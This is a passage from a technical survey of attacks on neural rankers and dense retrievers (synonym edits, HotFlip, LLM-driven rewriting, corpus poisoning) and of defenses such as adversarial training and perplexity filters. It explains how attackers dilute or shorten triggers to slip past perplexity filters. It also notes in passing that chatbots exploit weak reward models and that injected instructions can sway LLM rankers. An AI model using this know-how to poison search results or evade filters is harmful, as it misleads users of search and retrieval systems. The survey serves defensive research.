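The ListNet form of the loss is a KL divergence between these order probabilities, with the clean and attacked lists swapped relative to the first form. A hundred documents have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so calculating the full divergence is impractical. A common shortcut is to use only the probability that each document comes first. This reduces the ListNet form to Σ p′ᵢ · log(p′ᵢ / pᵢ), which is the first form with the two lists swapped. Liu and colleagues do not say how they calculated the loss.

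The ListMLE form is simpler. It takes the order of the clean list and computes how improbable that order is under the attacked scores:

L_adv = −log P(clean order | attacked scores).

Only one order matters here, and training is faster. The table below shows all three forms applied to the passport list, using the shortcut for ListNet. For comparison, it includes a case where the two most useful documents swap places.

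| Change to the list | KL | ListNet (first place only) | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Advertisement rises to second place (score 5.2) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 4.61 |
| Top two documents exchange scores | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4.12 |
| Advertisement rises to first place (score 9.3) | 0.74 | 7.39 | 12.87 |

Values are comparable within a column but not across columns, because the scales differ. KL penalizes the advertisement's jump to first place less than a fifth as much as a swap of two sound documents about passports. ListNet penalizes the jump almost twice as much as the swap, and ListMLE about three times as much. KL would penalize the advertisement more if it won by a wide margin, but the shop needs only a narrow one. ListMLE is also the only form that substantially penalizes the move to second place, which the pairwise loss barely penalizes either.

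### The experiment on MS MARCO

Liu and colleagues tested the recipes on MS MARCO passages. BM25 selected the top 100 candidates for each query, and the neural model reranked them. To create training attacks, they took 100,000 queries, a tenth of the total, and attacked ten candidates for each, excluding the labeled answer, which produced a million adversarial documents. Each attack could replace up to 20 words, about a third of an average passage. They set λ to 0.5.

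The test used 1,000 other queries. For each query, the researchers picked one document from each of nine rank ranges (11–20, 21–30, and so on to 91–100), attacked all nine, and put them back in the list. An attack counted as successful if the document rose by at least one position. The last column shows how far documents moved on average across the whole list, as a percentage. The results are for BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that became a common basis for rerankers.

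| Training of the BERT reranker | Clean MRR@10 | Attacked MRR@10 | Attack success (any rise) | Change across the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% | 32.3 |
| Random synonyms | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% | 18.9 |
| CertDR, a defense with a formal guarantee | 0.3202 | 0.3026 | 56.9% | 16.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% | 15.6 |
| PIAT with KL | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2% | 9.4 |
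| PIAT with ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% | 7.2 |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% | 7.9 |

(CertDR's success rate follows a different definition, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

Random synonym replacement accounts for a surprisingly large part of the effect. It reduces attack success by about 29 percentage points without any search for harmful edits, and plain adversarial training reduces it by only another eight. KL is the weakest of the three forms of PIAT, as expected, but its result is much closer to ListNet's than to that of plain adversarial training.

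The other two neural models in the experiment show the same pattern. For ConvKNRM, an older and weaker ranker, attack success fell from 95.1% to 61.3% with plain training and to 48.3% with ListNet. For PROP, a model pretrained specifically for ranking, it fell from 90.3% to 51.2% and 35.0%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of the candidate documents for one query. After plain adversarial training, some attacked documents had moved toward the correct answer, whereas after PIAT they stayed close to their originals. The loss should produce this behavior, but a two-dimensional plot of one query is weak evidence that it does so in general.

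### Clean quality against attacked quality

Plain adversarial training lowers BERT's clean MRR@10 by 0.0088 and raises its attacked MRR@10 by 0.0226. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many queries attackers target. If p is the share of queries with lists like those in the test, the defense pays off on average when

0.0226 · p > 0.0088 · (1 − p),

which means when p is above 28%. For random synonyms, the threshold is 58%. CertDR never reaches a break-even point by this measure, because its ranking of attacked lists is worse than that of the undefended model. These thresholds leave out the harm from promoted spam that MRR doesn't register. But they show that a defense with a small clean cost can still be a poor choice for a search engine where attacks are rare.

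One likely reason adversarial training reduces ranking quality on ordinary documents is that the attacks' edits imitate real signs of relevance. PRADA tends to pick synonyms that the ranker associates with the query. These words often indicate a good match in ordinary documents, so a model that learns to discount them will score some of those documents too low.

In this experiment, all three forms of PIAT ranked clean lists slightly better than standard training did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the second loss term, which lets the model learn from large numbers of unlabeled documents. But the gains were small, and for BERT, only the ListMLE result was significantly better than the best competing method. It is therefore safer to conclude that PIAT did not harm clean rankings.

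The balance between robustness and quality on clean lists still depends on λ, which Liu and colleagues varied from 0.2 to 0.8. Values at the high end made the model considerably easier to attack and improved clean quality very little. The model became slightly more robust at the low end, but its clean quality dropped noticeably.

Invariance may also have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. An honest author who rewrites a third of a passage may make it more useful, but a ranker trained to ignore changes of that size may not score the improved version much higher. And if the clean model overrates a document, the second term encourages it to overrate the edited version too.

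### Whether the defended models faced a new attack

How to interpret the fall from 92.1% to 36.1% depends on whether Liu and colleagues ran a new attack on each defended version of the neural models or reused the documents they had made against the undefended version. They don't state which they did, though they say that BM25 faced adversarial documents made against BERT.

An attack success rate of 36.1% would be an impressive result for the defense if the attack were new. An attack counts as successful if it raises a document by even one position, so PRADA would then have failed to find a single helpful synonym in almost two thirds of the documents.

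If the documents were reused, the figure would mean much less, because almost any retraining spoils some of the old edits. An edit that changes the new model's scores more or less at random still raises the document about half the time, so success rates around 50% can come from edits that no longer work as attacks. Under BM25, 56.4% of the documents rose even though the edits were made for a different model, which is close to the 55.1% for plain adversarial training. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because synonyms affect BM25 differently.

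Training and testing both used PRADA, so even a new PRADA attack couldn't show whether the model learned to resist synonym edits in general or only those PRADA tends to choose.

Liu and colleagues also appear not to have run the full min-max procedure. They describe generating the adversarial documents first and then training on them, and do not mention repeating the search as the model changed. This was probably to save time, since a single pass required a million attacks even after they limited it to a tenth of the queries. They acknowledge that PIAT covers only word substitution attacks and that its training examples take a long time to produce. They leave other attacks, including ones unseen in training, to future work.

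### Newer attacks and rerankers built on language models

PIAT's results come from the BERT era, and both attacks and rerankers have changed since. About a year later, several of the same researchers published a stronger attack, AttChain, in *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In AttChain, a large language model edits the target document over five rounds, using higher-ranked documents as examples and changing up to 25 words in total. The researchers tested it on MS MARCO web documents against BERT, PROP and RankLLM, a reranker trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings. RankLLM is built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, so it isn't a large language model itself. The table shows how many target documents reached the top ten when the editing model was GPT-3.5.

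| Attack | BERT, from ranks 30–60 | RankLLM, from ranks 30–60 | BERT, from the last five of 100 | RankLLM, from the last five of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 69.3% | 60.9% | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| IDEM | 85.6% | 79.2% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| AttChain | 94.9% | 87.5% | 39.1% | 31.6% |

RankLLM resists every attack somewhat better than BERT, but the difference between the two rankers is smaller than the difference between the PRADA and AttChain attacks. A better reranker therefore does not remove the need for a defense. AttChain also needed only 25 requests to the ranker on average, compared with 218 for PRADA. This makes the attack harder to notice, though defenders could in principle also use it to produce training examples with fewer requests.

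AttChain works phrases from better-ranked documents into the text rather than only swapping synonyms, so its edits can lie outside the set B(d, ε) on which PIAT trains. IDEM adds whole sentences, so its edits also fall outside the set. Invariance to synonym edits may still help against such changes, but the derivation doesn't imply that it will. Liu and colleagues didn't run AttChain against a PIAT-trained model, although that would have been a natural test of their earlier defense.

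Attacks have continued to improve. *Led to Mislead* (2026) presents CRAFT, which moved 19.0% of its easier target documents into RankLLM's top ten on queries from a 2019 search evaluation, compared with 15.9% for AttChain. The original AttChain study reported a rate of about 85% for easier targets, also with RankLLM and queries from the 2019 evaluation. The two studies probably chose their targets differently, so their rates aren't comparable.

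Some newer systems rerank directly with a large language model, which may compare two documents at a time, choose the best from a small set or put a whole list in order. Synonym training doesn't address attacks in which a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Qian and colleagues found in 2025 that such text can make a ranker disregard its task and favor the document that contains it, and *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) follows up on their work. PIAT would also need changes before it could train these rankers, because its losses compare numerical scores for each document, and a model that picks a winner or writes out an order may not produce any.

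The training method transfers more easily to rerankers that use a language model to compute a score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained one of these rerankers on several kinds of attack, then ran a new search for attacks against the trained model. The search still moved an irrelevant passage into first place in most cases, but it needed more edits to do so.

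## Adversarial training of first-stage retrievers, and transfer between attacks

Corpus poisoning targets the dense retriever, which needs its own form of adversarial training. A reranker can learn that a word looks out of place next to a particular query, but a dense retriever computes a passage's vector before any query arrives. An attacker can also use one planted passage for many queries. To train against this, a defender would have to search for the text with the highest average score over many queries, as GASLITE does, and repeat the search for each training passage. For rerankers, PIAT only had to search for edits that work for one query.

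The attacker may not need to know any queries. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, start from the vector of an existing document and produce a meaningless text with nearly the same vector. The new text then tends to be retrieved for the same queries as the original.

Searching for such texts is slow. In tests by Li and colleagues, an accelerated version of HotFlip took about seven and a half minutes per document, averaged over six collections, and they cite more than two hours for the original version. At the faster rate, producing 7,000 adversarial documents one after another would take about five weeks, and all of them would target the model as it was before training. The defender also has to recompute the vectors of the whole collection whenever training changes the retriever. Training therefore relies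 on substitutes that take less computation than a full attack.

### Shifting the word embeddings

The cheapest substitute doesn't change any words. A neural retriever begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its word embedding. These vectors are the model's input, whereas E(p) is its output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts them a little in the direction that increases the training loss. With x for the word embeddings of a text and L for the loss,

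x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; x)).

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient ∇ₓ L, so every number in x moves up or down by ε. If the gradient for three of the numbers is 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1, the numbers move by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss rises by about 0.1 · (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.052. The model then trains on both the original and the shifted text. This takes roughly one more pass through the model, instead of minutes of searching.

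Adversarial training with FGSM has improved BERT-based retrievers on ordinary queries, unfamiliar collections and queries with typos. But Tamber and colleagues point out that this work aimed to improve search results and did not test resistance to attackers.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one, which helps when the loss doesn't rise in a straight line. If δ is the total shift so far and g is the gradient at x + δ, one common version repeats

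δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ ),

where α is the step size. The projection Π leaves δ alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise shortens it to ε. Each step costs another pass through the model. Tamber and colleagues took only one step, from a random starting point, so their "PGD" is close to FGSM in cost and in spirit.

Neither method produces a text, because a shifted embedding almost never matches that of any of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT-based retrievers. A model can still learn from such inputs, but they may not prepare it for real attacks. If ε is small, the shifts are shorter than the distance between two words' embeddings, so a model that is stable under them may still fail when an attacker swaps a word. A large ε would include word swaps, but also many points that match no word, and a model that learned to ignore differences of that size could no longer tell some words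 apart.

### Swapping tokens and generating documents

HotFlip training uses real tokens. If w is a token in the passage, v a possible replacement, and e(w) and e(v) their embeddings, the estimated gain in the score s is

[ e(v) − e(w) ] · ∇s,

where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of w. After a single gradient computation, this formula ranks every replacement for every position. The estimate can be far off, because it extends a straight line over the long jump from one word to another, so a real attack checks the best candidates and repeats the process many times. For training, the defender can stop after one step.

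Li and colleagues offer a different shortcut, a learned generator. They first train a reconstruction model that recovers a text from the vectors the retriever computes for its individual tokens. It gets about 99% of the tokens right on a collection it hasn't seen. For each target document, they then train a small network that shifts these token vectors, and the reconstruction model turns the result back into words. The small network minimizes

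MSE − min(CE, 5).

MSE is the average squared distance between the old and new vectors, which must stay small for the new text to rank like the original. CE is high when the original tokens are improbable, which means the new text shares few words with the old one. The cap of 5 prevents the network from making the vectors less similar just to change more words.

This takes just under two minutes per document, about a quarter of the time HotFlip takes, but the attack is weaker at the top of the ranking. On Natural Questions, its documents reached the top ten for 49% of the queries, compared with 77% for HotFlip. The gap was narrower for the top fifty (70% and 82%).

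In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues generated one adversarial document for each of 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO. They used these documents as irrelevant examples to fine-tune SimLM, a dense retriever. The attack success rate fell on all six test collections, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to about 46%). An attack counted as successful if the adversarial document ranked above the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easy when a query has many relevant documents. Search quality barely changed. The improvement is modest, especially since training and testing used the same attack.

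### A comparison across three kinds of model

Tamber and colleagues provide the broadest test of adversarial training for retrievers. They trained and attacked three models that score texts. The first is a dense retriever the size of BERT-base that compares vectors by cosine similarity. The second is a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The third, a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, scores a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can learn to give better ones.

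Three of their attacks edit an irrelevant passage step by step until it ranks first for a given query. The simplest attack duplicates, deletes or rearranges words and introduces typos. HotFlip uses the target model's gradients to swap tokens. The third attack uses a separate language model to suggest words that fit the context, which produces more readable text and requires no access to the target's weights. At every step, the search keeps the 16 most promising versions of the passage and tries 16 changes to each. It stops after 512 steps if no version ranks first.

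The other two attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection adds the query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage ranks first.

For retrievers and rerankers, the 97 queries came from two search evaluations with human relevance labels. The step-by-step attacks started from three irrelevant passages per query. An edited passage had to outrank the whole MS MARCO collection for the retriever and 100 candidates for the reranker.

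The training methods imitate most of these attacks at low cost. For typos, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences, Tamber and colleagues made an altered copy p′ of each training passage p in a single step and added the penalty

w · max(0, s(q, p′) − s(q, p))²

to the ordinary loss. The penalty is zero unless the change raises the score, and the weight w sets the strength of the training. For injected queries, the penalty applies when the altered irrelevant passage scores above the relevant one. They also trained with PGD and with paraphrases, which the model had to score like the originals. Each method had a weak, a medium and a strong setting. A combined version used typos, HotFlip, PGD and both kinds of injection. No method trained on the context-based word swaps, so these test how well the defenses handle an unfamiliar attack.

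The table shows the results for the retriever, with the strong setting for the individual methods and the medium setting for the combination. It gives the average number of steps for the three editing attacks, counting a failure as 512 steps, and the success rate for the two injections.

| Training | Typos (steps) | HotFlip (steps) | Context-based swaps (steps) | Sentence injection | Query injection |
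|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63 | 16 | 34 | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Typos | 263 | 24 | 46 | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| HotFlip | 76 | 22 | 39 | 28.1% | 3.2% |
| PGD | 124 | 22 | 41 | 27.0% | 3.8% |
| Injection | 66 | 17 | 36 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Paraphrases | 67 | 17 | 36 | 28.2% | 3.7% |
| Combination | 163 | 24 | 44 | 10.4% | 1.3% |

HotFlip moved all the irrelevant passages into first place, regardless of how the retriever had been trained. The best defenses only increased the number of steps it needed from 16 to 24. If each step changes a different word, this means replacing about two fifths of an average passage rather than a little over a quarter.

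A 100% success rate is only weak evidence that the training fails, because 512 steps are enough to rewrite a whole passage. An attacker could use them to write a good answer, which the retriever should rank first. In one example from the study, a passage about trees ranked first for the query "is caffeine an narcotic" after 113 context-based swaps, but by then parts of it were about rats craving coffee. The number of steps an attack needs is therefore more informative than its success rate. By that measure, the training helps, but not much against HotFlip.

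Surprisingly, training on typos protected the retriever against HotFlip slightly better than training on HotFlip did. HotFlip training gave little protection against typos, raising the number of steps for the typo attack only from 63 to 76. Typos split words into unusual fragments, so training on them may expose the model to a wider range of strange inputs. The comparison is only approximate because Tamber and colleagues chose each method's settings by their effect on held-out loss, so "strong" does not mean equally strong for every method.

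### Rerankers and reward models

The same training worked better on the other two models. The table shows HotFlip's success rate, with the average number of steps in parentheses. For the reward model, success means a bad answer outscores the good one after the edits.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% (16) | 97.9% (62) | 95.3% (94) |
| Typos, strong | 100% (24) | 92.1% (168) | 70.0% (281) |
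| HotFlip, strong | 100% (22) | 89.0% (188) | 42.0% (382) |
| PGD, strong | 100% (22) | 97.6% (77) | 91.3% (132) |
| Combination, medium | 100% (24) | 94.5% (151) | 64.7% (272) |

HotFlip training tripled the number of steps an attack needed against the reranker but added only about a third for the retriever. The experiment can't separate the possible causes of this gap. The retriever uses fixed vectors that can't adjust to the query, it is by far the smallest of the three models, and its passages compete with millions of others, which could each explain the smaller gain. Size alone doesn't seem to make a model robust. Among three public reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the three-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack.

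Training on typos again helped against HotFlip, and it reduced the typo attack's own success rate against the reranker from 94.2% to 30.2%. Context-based swaps remained the hardest attack to defend against. They still succeeded in 97.0% of cases against the reward model with combined training, though they took 83 steps instead of 49.

Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. This training favors any answer that scores well, including answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so the chatbot acts as an adaptive attacker. When a language model judged the finished chatbots in pairs, those trained with the hardened reward models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%. This small but statistically significant difference suggests that the added robustness can withstand an attacker that keeps learning, although a similar test for search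 would need an author who adapts documents to the ranker over many rounds.

### Injected sentences and queries

Protection against edits hardly carries over to injections. In the retriever, typo, HotFlip and PGD training reduced the success rate of sentence injection only from 31.2% to between 27% and 28%. Some training made the reranker more vulnerable to injections. Weak typo training raised the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 28.9%, and strong PGD training raised that of query injection from 3.1% to 4.9%. Training on injections almost eliminated successful attacks of both kinds on the reranker (0.2% and 0.03% at medium strength), but made it slightly easier to attack with HotFlip. In the reward model, however, injection training also helped against edits.

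These low rates overstate the protection because they count a sentence injection as successful only if it raises the passage's score. An advertiser doesn't need a higher score, since a highly relevant passage can lose some of its score and still appear near the top. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) had measured this for undefended models by putting an unrelated sentence at the start of the top-ranked passage for each query and adding the altered copy to the collection. The copy ranked first in no more than 10% of cases with any of five dense retrievers, but reached the top five in 33% to 66%. The penalty in the later study doesn't prevent this, because it is zero whenever the score falls, even slightly.

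Tamber and Lin found that inserting one copy of the query moved a random passage to first place in at most 6.8% of cases with the five retrievers, whereas three copies did so in 12% to 20%. The later study tested query injection with only one copy, so it remains unclear whether the trained models would resist three.

### The cost to ordinary search

Tamber and colleagues measured ordinary search quality with NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which takes account of degrees of relevance and of all ten top positions. If relᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position i, the unnormalized score is

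DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10,

and NDCG@10 divides it by the score of the best possible order. In the passport example, suppose the correct answer has grade 3, the renewal advice has grade 1, and the other documents have grade 0. The correct order gives 3 + 0.63 = 3.63. When the luggage advertisement takes second place, the renewal advice drops to third and the sum is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so NDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.96. The reciprocal rank would have stayed at 1.

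Averaged over twelve test sets, the retriever with standard training scored 57.0 on a scale of 100.

| Training of the retriever | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.2 |
| HotFlip | 57.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| PGD | 57.4 | 58.1 | 57.3 |
| Injection | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Combination | | 57.7 | |

Most of these differences are too small to matter, and some may be chance. Medium PGD training brought the largest gain and strong HotFlip training the largest loss. On average, robustness training did not harm search, including for the reranker, which averaged 62.4 with the combined training and 61.5 without it.

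Strong PGD lowered the retriever's score on Natural Questions from 51.6 to 42.5, even though its training data included questions from this collection. This loss doesn't show in the average because scores rose on other datasets, such as from 82.6 to 85.7 on a fact-checking set. Someone running a search engine for questions like those in Natural Questions would lose more than a sixth of its quality. With the combined training, the retriever scored 52.7 on Natural Questions.

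On this evidence, the combination is the best choice for the retriever. At medium strength, it raised the number of steps HotFlip needed to 24, compared with 18 after training on HotFlip alone, and it almost equaled specialized training on sentence injection (10.4% compared with 10.2%). It also raised the number of steps needed for the unfamiliar word swaps from 34 to 44. Training took about 20 hours on one high-end GPU, so compute is not a major obstacle for a model of this size. For rerankers, specialized training was still better against HotFlip.

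### Training on false documents

Language models can also write training attacks quickly. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had one rewrite correct passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained a small dense retriever on triples of a query, the original d⁺ and the false version d⁻, using the loss

max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2).

The loss is zero only when the original scores at least 0.2 higher than the rewrite. If the original scores 0.80 and the rewrite 0.75, the loss is 0.15. This is hard for a retriever because both documents are about the right subject and the model has no way to check which one is true. It may learn to recognize the style of the rewrites instead.

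The results don't show a reliable benefit. An attack succeeded if the false document outranked the original and misled the chatbot that read it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, training reduced the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, but at 5%, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. In some conditions, an attack could affect as few as 33 queries. The rates of 6.1% and 9.1% match two and three successes out of 33, so a single query may explain the increase. On a medical collection, the trained retriever did about as well as the untrained one. Kumar and colleagues warn that the trained retriever may have overfitted to the three types of rewriting, and they excluded gradient-based attacks from their tests.

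### Stronger attacks on a hardened retriever

How strong a defense appears depends heavily on how long the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues ran the typo attack on two retrievers, a standard one and one with strong typo training. They used a smaller search, which could try about 8,000 versions of each passage, and their usual one, which could try about 131,000. With the smaller search, the attack succeeded in 72.2% of cases against the standard retriever and only 9.3% against the typo-trained one. With the larger search, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%.

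Their attacks are adaptive because each search uses the trained model's scores, and HotFlip also uses its gradients. If the attacker knows the query, a better optimizer could improve little on HotFlip's 100% success rate, except by needing fewer edits. But each search targeted only one query. Planting passages for queries that nobody has asked yet is harder, and the extra edits needed after adversarial training could matter more there. A trigger of about 100 tokens that covered half the queries on a topic before adversarial training might cover far fewer afterward.

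None of these studies tested that possibility. Li and colleagues tried only their own attack on the retrained model, and Tamber and colleagues did not use GASLITE or any other method that optimizes a passage for many queries. They have released their trained models, so someone else could run the test without repeating the training.

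## Perplexity and fluency filters

A filter removes the attacker's text before the ranker scores it, whereas adversarial training leaves the text in the collection and is meant to make the ranker score it correctly. The simplest filters check only how well a text reads, because many attacks produce badly written text. HotFlip and GASLITE produce gibberish, and PRADA's synonyms often don't fit their sentences. These filters don't need the ranker or the query, so a search engine can run them once on each document as it enters the collection.

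### Perplexity and dilution

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all N tokens and log is the natural logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, so the number is roughly how many equally likely continuations there are at each step. A perplexity filter removes every document above some threshold.

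Because the formula takes an average, a long document can hide a short trigger. Take a clean text of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −3. Its perplexity is e³, or about 20. Now replace ten of the tokens with a trigger that averages −9. The new average is

(190 · (−3) + 10 · (−9)) / 200 = −3.3,

and the perplexity rises only to about 27, which is unremarkable for a web page. The trigger on its own would have a perplexity of about 8,100. In a text of only 60 tokens, the same trigger would raise the perplexity to 55, so short passages give less cover.

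Scoring in windows counters this dilution. The filter computes the perplexity of each window of, say, 20 tokens and scores the document by the highest value. A window that contains the whole trigger and ten ordinary tokens has an average log-probability of −6 and a perplexity of about 400. If the boundary between two windows cuts the trigger in half, each window has a perplexity of only about 90, so the windows should overlap.

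Scoring more windows also raises the risk of a false positive. A foreign name, a list of spare parts or a line of code can give one passage of a legitimate page high perplexity. If one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, about 1% of ordinary documents with ten windows will be flagged. The retrieval experiments below scored whole texts, so they don't show how much windows would help.

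### Grammar models and the term-spam score

Perplexity does not distinguish bad writing from unusual subjects, because a rare chemical name is as hard to predict as a misplaced word. An acceptability model is a more direct test of grammar. It is a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It scores each text from 0 to 1, and the filter removes texts with low scores.

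Online Spam Detection (OSD), an older method from 2008, targets keyword stuffing. It relies mainly on TF-IDF, a weight that is high for words frequent in a document but rare in the rest of the collection. It also produces a score between 0 and 1, but here a high score means spam. TF-IDF ignores word order, so OSD can flag a fluent text that repeats its keywords and pass a garbled one that doesn't.

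All three methods need a threshold. A cautious defender can set it at the most extreme score in a large sample of legitimate documents, which gives zero false positives on that sample. Alternatively, the defender can collect known attacks and choose the threshold that best separates them from ordinary text.

### How well the filters recognize attacks

Chen and colleagues took the second approach in their benchmark of passages attacked with PRADA, PAT and IDEM. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, tried thresholds in small steps, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training set. The table shows the results on the test set, where half the passages are originals, so guessing would score 50%.

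| Filter | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 73.1% |
| Term spam (OSD) | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 59.2% |

Perplexity filtering works reasonably well only against PRADA, which spreads ill-fitting synonyms through the passage. PAT puts a short trigger before unchanged text, which dilutes the trigger's effect on perplexity and probably explains much of the filter's poor performance against PAT. The acceptability model detected 86.6% of PAT's passages, compared with 45.4% for perplexity, although both filters wrongly flagged about 26% of the original passages.

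OSD shows the opposite pattern and does best against IDEM, whose fluent linking sentences tend to add words from the query. Against PRADA it does slightly worse than guessing, flagging 25.8% of the attacked passages and 28.1% of the originals. Replacing a repeated keyword with a synonym may make a passage look less like keyword spam.

A different threshold would not make perplexity an effective filter. Chen and colleagues also tuned the threshold on each attack separately, which gives four thresholds. The columns show the share of passages with perplexity above each one.

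| Perplexity threshold | Originals flagged | PRADA flagged | PAT flagged | IDEM flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.9 | 16.8% | 69.8% | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| 44.0 | 26.5% | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% |
| 35.0 | 38.1% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 41.0% |
| 24.3 | 57.5% | 88.9% | 74.8% | 62.4% |

A perplexity filter never flags a much higher share of IDEM's attacked passages than of the originals. The lowest threshold catches 62.4% of the attacked passages but would also remove more than half the collection. The perplexities of the two groups overlap almost completely, which fits the earlier finding that IDEM's passages had slightly lower perplexity on average than the text it attacked.

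The acceptability model depends less on which attack the defender knows. With a threshold tuned only on PRADA, its accuracy over all three attacks was 73.0%, almost the same as with a threshold tuned on all three. The model is never trained on attacks, so it can't overfit to one. But most of its accuracy comes from PRADA and PAT, which produce ungrammatical text, while IDEM's text is mostly grammatical.

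### Why filtering made search worse

Chen and colleagues then applied the filters to whole candidate lists of up to 1,000 documents, at most three of them adversarial. They used the thresholds tuned on all attacks.

| Filter | MRR@10 | Relevant passages lost per query | Adversarial documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 0.3919 | | |
| None, under attack | 0.3599 | | |
| Perplexity | 0.2734 | 0.31 | 49.3% |
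| Acceptability | 0.3040 | 0.26 | 72.4% |
| Term spam (OSD) | 0.1215 | 0.74 | 46.9% |

All three filters did far more damage than the attacks. In a full list with three adversarial documents, the perplexity filter removes one or two of them and about 260 ordinary ones. Most MS MARCO queries have only one passage labeled as relevant, so the 0.31 in the table means roughly three queries in ten lose that passage and score 0.

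That loss alone would lower MRR@10 from 0.36 to about 0.25. The actual result is a little better because the filter also removes, on average, 2.5 documents that ranked above the relevant passage. Only 0.13 of those 2.5 are adversarial, so little of this gain comes from stopping attacks. The rest are ordinary passages, some of which probably also answered the query.

OSD wrongly flags about 30% of the ordinary candidates and removes 0.74 relevant passages per query. A passage that answers a question will naturally repeat the question's words. OSD treats such repetition as a sign of spam, so it is most likely to remove relevant passages.

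Part of the damage comes from the thresholds, which suit an equal mix of original and adversarial passages. When Chen and colleagues tuned them for MRR@10 instead, the perplexity threshold rose from 44 to 472. The perplexity filter then caught 1.2% of the adversarial documents, and MRR@10 returned to 0.3599, the same as without a filter. The acceptability filter caught 0.1%. OSD caught none, and its MRR@10 of 0.3593 was slightly below the unfiltered result.

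For each of the three filters, MRR is highest with the filter off. But MRR doesn't capture much of the promoted spam, and a search engine operator who cares more about spam than about losing an occasional answer might prefer an intermediate threshold.

### Early evidence from poisoned word vectors

None of the attacks in the benchmark adapted to the filter under test. An earlier paper, *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), tested an attacker who did account for a perplexity filter. It studied word embeddings such as GloVe, which represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it in a large text collection. The attacker adds word sequences to that collection to move one word closer to another in the vector space.

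Poisoning a model's training data differs from corpus poisoning in the sense used here, but it can also manipulate search. Some search systems expand a query with related words, which they find by comparing word vectors. Schuster and colleagues exploited this to make a résumé search engine rank a chosen résumé first for queries containing terms such as "iOS" or "devops".

The first version of the attack produced word sequences with high perplexity. Schuster and colleagues then changed the sequences until their perplexity matched the range of real sentences from the collection. The attacker did not need to know the details of the defender's language model. Aggressive filtering removed most of the genuine collection and still did not stop the attack. A dense retriever is a different target, but its defender has the same problem, because no threshold can separate two groups of texts with the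 same range of perplexities.

### Fluent and short triggers in GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter on the poisoning attack. They planted ten passages for each of eight subjects in MS MARCO and targeted E5, a dense retriever that uses cosine similarity. Without a defense, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 70.4% of the test queries on average. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among legitimate passages, so it produced no false positives.

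Even this lenient filter stopped the standard version of GASLITE, whose long trigger makes up most of the passage and leaves little ordinary text to dilute it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then built three adaptive versions. The most direct one adds a perplexity term to the objective. With c for the mean vector of the targeted queries, the attacker looks for the passage p that maximizes

E(p) · c − α · log PPL(p),

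where a larger α puts more weight on fluency. This is the attacker's general formula from the earlier section, with log-perplexity as the suspicion score. They chose α so that the passages would have about the same perplexity as the average legitimate passage, well inside the filter's limit. The second version restricts the choice of tokens instead, considering only those in the top 1% of GPT-2's predictions at each position. The third simply shortens the trigger from 100 tokens to ten.

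A shorter trigger is harder to detect by perplexity. Suppose the attacker's message has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and the trigger's tokens average −9. With a 100-token trigger, the perplexity of the whole passage is about 2,000. With a ten-token trigger, it is about 90, which many legitimate web passages exceed.

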